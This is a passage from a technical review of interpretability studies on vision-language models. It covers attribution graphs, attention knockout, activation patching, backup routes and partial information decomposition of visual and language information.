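Here a_s is the activation of the source s. The virtual weight w_{s→t} is how much the input to the target t would rise if the source's activation rose by one. It covers every path from s to t that does not pass through another feature. Attention weights and normalisation factors would normally change along with the hidden states, so the researchers freeze them at their values on one prompt. The target's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, but the graph describes only that prompt.

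Suppose a "must stop" feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1.0. A "red lamp" feature with an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. A "question about stopping" feature with an activation of 1.5 and a virtual weight of 0.6 contributes 0.9. Together they supply 1.7, which is enough to activate the "must stop" feature, though neither would be enough alone. The two edges look like separate contributions, as in an attribution map. To see that the "must stop" feature needs both, a researcher must also know its threshold or trace the same photograph with the question "May I go?"

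A graph can match the model's output and still describe the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer text model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of test prompts. Adding back the errors recorded on a prompt makes the outputs match exactly, but only because the errors contain whatever the transcoder missed. To test the mechanism itself, the researchers changed individual features and found that the effects generally followed the graph, with some deviations.

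### Circuits in Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues extended this method to images in February 2026. They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. Each transcoder had about 164,000 features, at most 48 of which could be active at a position. The training data were 144,000 text samples, 144,000 captioned photographs from ImageNet, and 72,000 images with questions and answers.

Naming the features was harder than in a text model, because visual tokens have no words attached. Yang and colleagues therefore used attention rollout in the vision encoder to show which part of the photograph a token drew on. They acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Human experts then grouped features with similar roles and drew a simplified circuit from the full graph.

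In these circuits, features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only from about layer 20. One such feature responded to both images of Mars and the word "Mars". Features in earlier layers mostly responded to either images or text. However, when the model was given an image of a sum, image vectors activated numeral features in the lower layers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that simple content may combine earlier.

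Layer 20 is not directly comparable with the depths from LENS, because Yang and colleagues judged the meaning of individual features in a few examples, while Kachko and colleagues counted neighbourhoods across a large dataset. Neither result identifies the first layer where the question and the image affect each other.

The circuits also contained associations that nobody had specified. A picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though it showed neither. A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea cucumbers.

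### The six-finger error

Yang and colleagues also traced a wrong answer. They showed the model a hand with six fingers and asked it to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", and it answered 5. The score for 6 was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

The graph contained a direct path from the image vectors, through features for a hand and the number five, to the output "5". The important hand feature was visual and did not depend on the word "hand". The researchers found no feature for the number six or for six objects, although they had found features for groups of three objects elsewhere. They concluded that the model associated the look of a hand with five rather than counting the fingers.

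The path explains well why the model preferred 5, but not why 6 scored so low. The vision encoder may not have recorded the extra finger, or the language model may not have used that information, and Yang and colleagues consider both possible. The absence of a feature for six doesn't show which happened, because the transcoder may not have learned one, or the information may be in the transcoder's error. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used probes to study similar mistakes in two Qwen models and often found the true count in an intermediate layer. A useful next test would be to probe Gemma's visual tokens for the number of fingers.

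### Steering and patching the circuits

To check that features cause an output, Yang and colleagues changed them during a run. If a feature has activation z and direction d, setting it to a new value v changes the hidden state to

h + (v − z) d

Circuit patching, unlike steering, takes its new feature values from a run on another input. In one experiment, researchers traced the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars and again with a picture of Earth. In the Mars run, they then suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones for Earth. Later features and the final output changed to Earth.

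This is stronger evidence than a list of active features, because changing the features changed the answer. However, Yang and colleagues made all the changes in a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward networks, and judged the results by inspection. The experiment therefore shows that the features control the answer in the substitute model, but not how often the same change would work in the original.

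The method has other practical limits. Building one graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and finding example inputs for its roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 hours of processor time. Yang and colleagues say that quantitative evaluation is difficult because experts draw each circuit by hand. They studied only Gemma 3, so the results may depend on details of that model, such as its two-way attention within images.

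Some of the visual features were near-duplicates. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer tend to rediscover a feature that persists across layers, so one concept appears as several nodes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar design for VLMs. They also lack a reliable way to extract features for simple properties such as colours and patterns, which they believe the early layers contain. For the traffic light, a researcher would need to trace the lamp's colour.

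### Tracing grounded and hallucinated answers

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (May 2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on the same Gemma model. They trained both on 500 million tokens, with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. Averaged over the layers, the transcoders left 4.9% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs unexplained, and the SAEs 4.8%. Any difference in their explanations is therefore unlikely to come from how accurately they reconstruct those outputs.

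For a chosen word in a caption, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by the effect of its direction on that word's score. They added up the results for each image patch and removed the ten patches with the highest totals. In their examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs. These examples are individual captions, so they don't give a reliable estimate of the average difference.

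They also paired photographs with questions that do not need one, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches then had almost no effect. This alone is a weak test of the method, because removing any patches should have little effect if the model can answer without the image. The graphs, which are more informative, showed very few connections between the visual tokens and the answer, as expected if the image played no part.

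Damianos and colleagues next tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They measured five properties of the graphs for 150 of Gemma's answers to questions about images, of which GPT-5 had labelled 50 as correct and 100 as hallucinated. In the hallucinated answers, the paths covered a shorter distance between tokens (64.5 positions on average, against 69.6), and the strongest feature had a slightly larger share of the total activation (5.3% against 5.0%). A simple classifier using all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing in the same test, which is too weak for a useful detector. The distance between tokens may also partly reflect the length of the question or answer.

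The features were often broad. Across 10,000 captioned photographs, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for just one text token, while about half were active for 21 to 100 different tokens. Damianos and colleagues conclude that the features are not monosemantic, meaning they do not each stand for a single concept. But their criterion is strict, because a good "red light" feature should respond to "red", "stop" and "signal". The token count therefore does not show how many features mix unrelated concepts.

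### Why attention moved the information

Both circuit studies leave out how the text determines which part of the image the model attends to, a step that matters especially for fusion. Suppose a photograph contains a red traffic light and a blue car. Attention must bring the traffic light's colour to the text positions if the question is "What colour is the traffic light?", and the car's colour if it is "What colour is the car?" An attribution graph for each question can show which colour arrived. But because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it cannot explain how the words "traffic light" directed attention to the traffic light in the image.

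As a result, an input can look unimportant in a graph even though it directed the model's attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in which a text model completes the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect it acted mainly by changing where the model attended.

Yang and colleagues kept attention frozen, so their circuits can trace what reached a text position from the image, but not why that position attended to one patch instead of another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since introduced a way to explain attention patterns in language models through interactions between features, and to add this information to attribution graphs. In a VLM, the relevant interaction might be between a "traffic light" feature at a word in the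 question and a "lamp" feature at a visual token.

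## Interventions on the flow of visual information

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to test what a model would do if information had to travel another way, which an attribution graph cannot show. Attention knockout stops one group of positions from attending to another. Activation patching replaces hidden states with those from a run on a different input. Like steering, both methods change the model's computation during a run and measure the effect on its answer, but they don't need a dictionary of features.

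### Blocking attention between positions

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so a researcher can close a route by editing the attention mask. To stop the positions in group T from reading those in group S, the researcher sets

M′_ij = −∞ if i is in T and j is in S

M′_ij = M_ij otherwise

The softmax then gives every blocked pair a weight of zero and scales up the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. A knockout therefore amplifies the other sources as well as removing the blocked one. Suppose the last position of the prompt gives a weight of 0.5 to the lamp's visual token, 0.3 to the word "colour" and 0.2 to a start marker. Blocking the lamp's token raises the weights for "colour" and the start marker to 0.6 and 0.4.

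When the image comes first in the prompt, its information can reach the last position in two main ways:

- On the direct route, the last position reads the visual tokens itself.
- On the text-mediated route, the question tokens read the visual tokens, and the last position reads the question tokens.

Researchers usually block a route in a window of neighbouring layers and slide the window through the model. If accuracy falls, the model needed that route at that depth.

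### Two conflicting results

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence for the direct route. They put 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" to LLaVA-1.5 and began each answer with "It is a", so the next word had to name the object. To find where the model held the object's identity, they first replaced the visual tokens for the object and their immediate neighbours with an average token. This made 87% of the correct answers wrong, while replacing 40 random tokens changed none.

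Neo and colleagues then blocked the last position from attending to the same tokens. This had no effect in the first ten layers. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 lowered performance to 0.82 of the normal level, and blocking it in all layers lowered performance to 0.67. They conclude that the model extracts the object's identity directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers. They also tested an earlier suggestion that the model first summarises the image in its last row of visual tokens, but blocking that row from attending to the others made no difference.

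However, two thirds of the performance remained when the object's tokens were blocked in every layer, so the last position must often have received the object's identity in some other way.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the same technique and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, using only questions the model answered correctly. They blocked nine layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60%.

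In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. A second drop, of about 21% for four of the six question types, appeared around layer 10. Blocking attention from the last position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the last position to the image had little effect, except for a slight drop on open questions about an attribute.

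Zhang and colleagues also separated the patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. The other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and the object patches for most of the second. The researchers infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects. For example, the word "light" might receive information about a street before the colour of the lamp.

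*What's in the Image?* (2024) supports the text-mediated route for image descriptions. When attention from the generated words to the image was blocked, the descriptions still had an F1 score of 0.4 out of 1 (F1 combines accuracy and completeness). The model failed completely when attention from the prompt to the image was blocked.

### Patching in states from a second image

Activation patching keeps every connection open and changes the hidden states at some positions. The researcher runs the model with the same question on two photographs, for example one with a red traffic light and a counterfactual version with a green one. During the red-light run, the researcher replaces the hidden states at one group of positions with those from the green-light run, then lets the model finish. If the answer changes to "green", the copied states contained the colour and the later layers used it.

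*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, published in July 2026, measures the change with a restoration score. Let x be the original input, x̃ the counterfactual input and ỹ the correct answer to x̃:

restoration score = [P(ỹ | x, patched) − P(ỹ | x)] / [P(ỹ | x̃) − P(ỹ | x)]

A score of 0 means that patching had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it made the counterfactual answer as likely as the counterfactual photograph does. The researchers limit the score to this range and use only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly.

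Here is a case with made-up probabilities. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.02 for the red photograph and 0.92 for the green one. If patching the question tokens at layer 25 raises the probability to 0.74, the score is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.8. The researcher repeats this for other layers and positions:

| Patched states (invented example) | P("green") after patching | Restoration score |
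|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens, layer 5 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Question tokens, layer 5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Visual tokens, layer 25 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Question tokens, layer 25 | 0.74 | 0.8 |

In this example, the colour that determines the answer moves from the visual tokens to the question tokens somewhere between layers 5 and 25.

### The route depends on the task

*Pathways* applies this method to three tasks. In recognition, the model identifies an object; in spatial relations, it locates one object relative to another; and in localization, it locates an object in the picture. Each task has 400 computer-generated images of coloured shapes and a set of natural photographs.

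In the main test, the researchers patched the text tokens in all layers with states from the counterfactual run. The visual tokens then supported one answer and the text tokens another, so the model's choice showed which it relied on. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

| Task | Images | Answers following the visual tokens | Answers following the text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0% |
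| Recognition | Natural | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Natural | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | Natural | 10.1% | 89.9% |

The model used the direct route for recognition and the text-mediated route for spatial relations. Patching one layer at a time led to the same conclusion. For relations, the visual tokens controlled the answer in early layers, the text tokens in intermediate layers and the last position in late ones. For recognition, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer.

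In localization tasks, visual information took different routes through the model for photographs and drawings. The researchers suggest that natural scenes contain distracting objects, so the model must first find the object in the question. This is plausible, but the photographs differ from the drawings in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the explanation by adding distractors to the drawings.

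Listing the permitted answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route but hardly changed accuracy. Rewording the question without listing answers did not change the route for any task.

These results explain much of the earlier conflict. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name objects without offering options. Three of the six question types in Zhang and colleagues' study offered two options, as in "wood or metal?", and others required comparing objects. The only type in that study that showed some direct flow was an open question.

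The other models mostly showed a similar pattern. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B but had lower restoration scores for text. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text-mediated route for localization even on synthetic images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 79.5% of answers about relations between shapes followed the text tokens, compared with 100% in the 32B version. The natural recognition test has only 61 pairs for the 4B model, and none of the three tasks asks about colour. A model might get "red" directly from the lamp's token and still need the question tokens to answer "Must I stop?", but this would need a separate test.

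*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) confirms the result for spatial relations by patching LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral after swapping the positions of two objects. The most effective states to patch were again the visual tokens in early to middle layers, then the words naming the two objects, then the last position. Patching the visual tokens changed both the answer and the location information measured directly at the words naming the objects. Patching only the visual tokens inside the objects' outlines worked less well than patching the whole rows or columns that contained them, so some of the location information lies outside the outlines.

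In another test, Song, Paperno and Gatt kept the picture the same but changed the question from "Is X to the left or right of Y?" to "Is Y to the left or right of X?" Patching the visual tokens then had almost no effect, as expected, because the causal mask prevents these tokens from attending to the question that follows them.

Patching whole hidden states doesn't show how a model first encoded position. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left every pixel in place and changed only the position codes, giving each image patch the horizontal position it would have in a mirrored image. When they did this inside the vision encoder, three models gave the same answer as for an actually mirrored image on 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions. Mirroring the horizontal position numbers in the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of answers.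 The spatial information that later travels through the question tokens therefore seems to come mainly from the vision encoder.

When there are only two possible answers, though, any disturbance that changes the model's answer looks like a successful mirroring. Cui and colleagues found that shifting the position code by half the image also flipped most answers. They also shuffled the positions at random as a control. The share of answers flipped was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the shuffle reversed the order of the two objects than when it preserved it, so the order matters, but part of the original effect comes from disruption. The same problem can affect patching experiments on yes-or-no questions such as "Must I stop?"

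### Backup routes

The main warning in *Pathways* concerns knockout. The researchers blocked each connection in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B and measured the change in accuracy on natural images, in percentage points:

| Task | Last position cannot read the image | Question cannot read the image | Last position cannot read the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
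| Localization | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching had shown that the model normally uses the direct connection from the image to the last position for recognition. Knocking out that connection did not impair recognition, because the model can switch to the text-mediated route. Knockout results alone would wrongly suggest that the direct route plays no part in recognition, since they show what a model can do without a connection, which can differ from what it normally does.

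A second experiment shows that the text tokens hold enough information to identify the shape or object. The researchers gave the model an image of random noise and patched in the text states from a run on the real image. The model named the shape correctly in 100% of synthetic cases and the object in 81.9% of natural ones. In the earlier patching test, the text tokens contained the same kind of information, but the visual tokens contained a competing answer, and the model gave that answer instead.

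This experiment also showed a limit of the restoration score. For localization on synthetic images, the score was only 0.08, although the model always ranked the correct position first among the four permitted answers. Its most likely word was almost always "center", which was not one of the four. The patched states preserved the ranking of the permitted answers but not the probability of the correct one.

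In Qwen3-VL-4B, the text-mediated route can replace the direct one almost completely, but the evidence for the reverse is weaker. Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question reduced accuracy on spatial relations by 34.9 points, so the direct route was only a partial substitute. Blocking the flow from the question to the last position reduced accuracy much less, perhaps because the model switched to the direct route, or perhaps because information passed through special tokens, such as the markers around the user's turn, which the researchers had not blocked.

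LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this account less well. Patching indicated that it recognised objects by the direct route, but stopping the question tokens from attending to the image tokens lowered its accuracy on shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. This happened even though the last position could still attend to every visual token. Perhaps blocking this attention in all layers leaves the question tokens in a state so unfamiliar that the model can no longer use the visual information it gets directly. The drop would then reflect damage from the knockout rather than the model's normal route.

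The strength of the backup also seems to vary between models. The natural recognition test in *Pathways* uses questions from Neo and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-4B lost no accuracy on them when its last position could not read any visual tokens, whereas LLaVA-1.5 had lost a third of its performance when its last position was blocked only from reading the visual tokens around the object.

Text-only models also have backups, though *Pathways* describes them as partial. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a model's main circuit to find the components that become important only afterwards. It concludes that an explanation of a model with backups should include how the model redistributes work after damage, because a circuit found in the intact model may stop explaining the model's behaviour once someone changes the model.

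Patching can also trigger a backup if the second input is noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common version, which adds enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance and then restores one component at a time. The noise removes any competing visual information, as in the experiment with the noise image. A component that restores the answer under these conditions can carry it, but the model may rely on a different component when it processes an ordinary photograph.

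### The depth at which the image stops mattering

Blocking or deleting the image at different layers can also show when a model has finished extracting what it needs from it. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the hidden states of all visual tokens to zero at one layer at a time, in seven models and on six benchmarks. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this at a few layers, nearly all among the first twenty. It was mostly stable when they did it after layers 18 to 20, which suggests that the text positions already held the necessary visual information.

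A different test gave a similar depth for fusion in Qwen2.5-VL. Researchers made the model answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and rose notably after it. But an intermediate layer may contain the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet decode, so this test alone could place fusion too late.

In several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, zeroing the visual tokens at a much later layer, such as layer 29, lowered accuracy again. Song, Li and colleagues call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. They support the idea with the Hellinger distance between each layer's attention to the image and that of the final layer:

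H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σ_j (√p_j − √q_j)² )

Here p_j and q_j are the shares of attention that visual token j receives in the two layers. The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps with no overlap. It generally decreased with depth but rose again at layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT.

The comparison to a second glance has a problem. If the zeros persist into later layers, zeroing the tokens at layer 25 also deprives layer 29 of the image, so it should lower accuracy too. A drop only when the tokens are zeroed at layer 29 would then suggest that the sudden change in the vectors disrupts that layer. Blocking attention to the image only in the layers around 29 would separate the two explanations.

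Song, Li and colleagues also used the differences between layers to improve the models. Some irrelevant regions of an image receive high attention in nearly every layer, so they subtracted an early layer's attention map from the final layer's, which largely cancelled these regions. They then kept the parts of the image where attention increased most and gave them to the model again. This "contrastive attention" improved results on several benchmarks without any training. The improvement shows that the selected regions are useful, but not that the original answer depended on them.

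### A single gate in some native models

The experiments described so far used models that attach a vision encoder to a language model. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch to generate both images and text. In these two, most of the visual information passes through a single position, the end-of-image marker.

The marker attracts a large share of attention. In Chameleon-7B, it received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt between layers 2 and 6. High attention alone proves little, and some other heavily attended positions contained almost no information about the objects in the image. So Serra and colleagues blocked the text from reading either the marker or all the ordinary visual tokens:

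| Model | Task | Normal score | Marker blocked | Visual tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking one marker damaged Chameleon more than blocking every visual token. LLaVA-OneVision lost nothing when the marker was blocked but failed completely without the visual tokens. In Emu3, the marker mattered more for captions and the visual tokens mattered more for questions. A caption needs a summary of the whole picture, whereas a question may concern a detail that a single vector does not preserve, such as the colour of a distant traffic light.

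Patching confirmed that the marker controls the answer in Chameleon and Emu3. The researchers replaced the marker's hidden state for a photograph of one animal with its hidden state for a photograph of a different animal. At the best layers, Chameleon then favoured the second animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%. The same change had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Training can change the gate, so it isn't fixed by the architecture. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the marker blocked, it learned to pass visual information through other tokens, and its performance without the marker approached the normal level. They suggest three possible causes of the gate: training to generate images, training from scratch, and an image tokenizer that records local detail rather than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three features, so the comparison cannot separate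 their effects. It also doesn't show whether a model such as Gemma 4 12B, which has no vision encoder but generates only text, would develop a gate.

*Pathways* excludes markers from both its visual and its text token groups, so using the same groups in Chameleon would miss the main route.

### Models that process sound and video

Recent studies have extended these experiments to models that also process sound. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) used knockout on two families of audio-visual models, with multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. Information from both the video and the sound reached the question tokens in the middle layers, then moved from there to the last position in the late layers. The models relied mainly on video for questions they could answer from the picture, and on both video and sound for questions about what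 someone had said.

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, blocking all text tokens from attending to the video and sound from layer 31 onwards left accuracy practically unchanged (42.5%, against 42.2% without blocking). Attention weights alone would have suggested that the model was still using the video, because the last position's attention to it jumped at layer 31. Most of this attention went to a few attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

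*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) studied captions instead, by blocking the generated words' access to the sound or the video. According to Suharitdamrong and colleagues, it concluded that sound and vision are combined in deep layers. They suspect that sinks explain this result, but acknowledge that information may flow differently in captioning than in question answering.

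When the prompt contained several separate images and sound clips, information took two parallel routes. In one type of question, the model had to match a reference, such as a sound, to one of four candidate images. Information from the candidates and the question text went through the reference, which came later in the prompt. Information from the candidates also went through the letters of the answer options. Blocking the flow of information from the wrong options' letters to the last position made the correct answer more likely, so the options compete.

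The researchers could delete tokens once the model had passed on their information. On questions about speech, accuracy was 50.25% normally and 49.75% after they removed the video and sound tokens at layer 26 and most of the question tokens at layer 29. This is good evidence that the late layers don't need those tokens. The evidence about which route the information normally takes is weaker, because knockout can activate a backup route and listing the possible answers can favour the text-mediated route. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest patching as a next step.

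In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied four models given only sound and text, and found that audio information reached the output both directly and through the prompt. In transcription, the generated words depended strongly on direct access to the audio tokens. When the models answered questions about recordings, blocking the prompt's access to the audio, or the answer's access to the prompt, did more damage than blocking the answer's direct access to the audio.

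The tasks also differed in how much performance dropped on an unusual input, two recordings joined together. Audio-Flamingo-Next's word error rate in transcription rose only slightly, from 1.68% to 1.86%. Its accuracy on spoken commands was 96.7% with single recordings but 43.7% with joined ones, where the questions also asked about order and position. Probes could still recover the correct attributes from the prompt tokens in the middle and later layers, so the information had reached the text positions. The model probably failed afterwards, when it had to use that information to produce an answer.

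## Measuring how much information is joint

Knockout and patching trace the route that visual information takes, but they don't measure how much of the information about an answer requires both the image and the question. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID), a method for separating out this joint information.

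### Four kinds of information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If V is the image, L the question and Y the answer, PID splits the information that V and L together give about Y into four terms:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

- Redundancy (R) is information that either input supplies on its own.
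- Vision-unique information (U_V) comes only from the image.
- Language-unique information (U_L) comes only from the question.
- Synergy (S) is available only when image and question are considered together. FlowGuard, a safety method, uses the same word for a different quantity.

The terms must also match what each input reveals alone:

I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(L; Y) = R + U_L

In the traffic-light table, suppose both lights are equally common, both questions are equally common, and the light is independent of the question. The answer is "yes" half the time, so there is 1 bit to explain. Neither input alone makes either answer more likely, so I(V; Y) and I(L; Y) are both 0. If no term can be negative, then R, U_V and U_L are all 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

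### Rival definitions

PID has three equations for four unknown terms, so researchers must also define one of the terms. In the traffic-light example, ruling out negative values was enough to determine all four, but usually the result depends on which definition they choose.

Suppose the model must instead report both the colour of the light and which of the two questions the user asked. The answer contains 2 bits, one from each input. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the minimum information that either input gives about each possible answer, averaged over the answers. Each input gives 1 bit about every answer, so their rule yields 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though the light and the question share no information. A 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues takes the smallest amount of information the two inputs together could give about the answer, with each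 input's own relation to the answer held fixed, and counts only the information above that minimum as synergy. It gives 1 bit of vision-unique information, 1 bit of language-unique information and no synergy, which seems more sensible here.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no definition can have all of three basic properties that researchers might want. The first is that no term is negative, and the second is that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. The third is a chain rule, under which the information about a two-part answer equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known.

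### An 82% share for language

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied PID to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used six types of question about photographs, with at least 900 correctly answered examples of each. For each layer, they took four steps:

1. They averaged the hidden states at the image positions into one vector, and those at the question positions into another.
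2. They reduced the number of dimensions, keeping 95% of the variance.
3. They used an invertible neural network to make the distribution of the reduced vectors approximately Gaussian.
4. They calculated mutual information from correlations, using the formula for Gaussian variables, I(A; B) = −½ log(1 − ρ²), and derived the four terms from it.

The results for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, as shares of the total, were:

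| Question type | Redundancy | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose attribute | 5.9% | 10.6% | 74.5% | 9.0% |
| Choose category | 24.2% | 16.6% | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| Choose relation | 0.6% | 2.5% | 93.6% | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 3.2% |
| Logical question about objects | 0.5% | 4.3% | 92.7% | 2.6% |
| Query attribute | 0.1% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 2.5% |

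On average, language-unique information made up about 82% and vision-unique information about 6%. Wu and colleagues report synergy below 2%, but their figures are above that for every question type and average between 5% and 6%. Vision-unique information was highest at the start of the network and then declined, while language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave almost the same results, although it shares its vision encoder with LLaVA-1.5-7B and has a closely related language model.

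Wu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly translate visual evidence into language representations, which they call modal transduction, and do little genuine fusion.

### Where information sits and where it came from

In this study, "language" means the question positions, which also receive information from the image. In their knockout study of LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues found that this transfer happens in the lower to middle layers. Language-unique information in a late layer is therefore information located only at the question positions, even if it came from the image.

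The traffic-light example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model copies the lamp's colour to the question positions and then works out the answer there:

| Stage | Image positions hold | Question positions hold | Language-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour | Question | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After copying | Colour | Question and colour | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After combining | Colour | Answer | 1 bit | 0 bits |

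Once the colour has reached the question positions, they alone determine the answer, and the image positions add nothing. Synergy therefore falls to zero before the model has combined the inputs, and stays at zero after it has combined them perfectly. This holds for any definition of PID without negative terms. Successful fusion at the question positions would produce low synergy in late layers, so low synergy there is not evidence against fusion.

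The input layer would be a fairer place to look for synergy, because the question positions contain no image information yet. Wu and colleagues found synergy below 15% of the total there, as in every other layer. But their method could easily have missed synergy. The Gaussian formula uses only correlations, and in the traffic-light example the answer is uncorrelated with the light and with the question. Transforming each of them separately doesn't change that, so the formula would give 0 bits in total instead of 1 bit of synergy.

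Averaging the image positions can also hide synergy. Suppose each object's vector is the sum of a direction for the object and a direction for its colour. A red traffic light beside a blue car then has the same average as a blue traffic light beside a red car. The average shows which colours are present but not which object has which colour, which is needed to answer a question about the traffic light's colour. Real hidden states may preserve some of this information, for example through a separate feature for "red light". Wu and colleagues obtained similar patterns by taking the maximum in each dimension instead, but this also merges all the objects into one vector.

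### What blocking the image changed

To test their account causally, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question positions to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted three increases in the last layer. Vision-unique information would rise because it was trapped at the image positions, synergy would rise because the model had to process both inputs jointly in a less efficient way, and the total would rise because of the extra effort. The changes were:

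| Question type | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total | Language-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose relation | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Logical question about objects | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| Query attribute | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| Compare attributes | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Choose attribute | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Choose category | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

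All three predictions held for only two of the six types. Wu and colleagues expected weaker effects where redundancy is high, because the model could get the same information another way. This fits the category questions, where redundancy is about 25% of the total, but not the attribute comparisons, where it is about 1%. Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. For category questions, the paper gives the unblocked model's synergy as 3.30 bits in one place and 3.50 in another. The blocked model had 3.37 bits, so whether synergy rose or fell depends on which figure is right.

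The last column is the hardest to reconcile with translation. Blocking the route from the image to the question positions increased language-unique information for three question types and reduced it by at most 3.3% for the others. If most of this information were visual information copied along that route, blocking it should have removed most of it. With the route blocked, 92% of the information for relation questions still counted as language-unique. Much of it may therefore come from the wording of the question, or from the way the method estimates information. Zhang and colleagues showed by blocking the route that it still matters to the model's answers.

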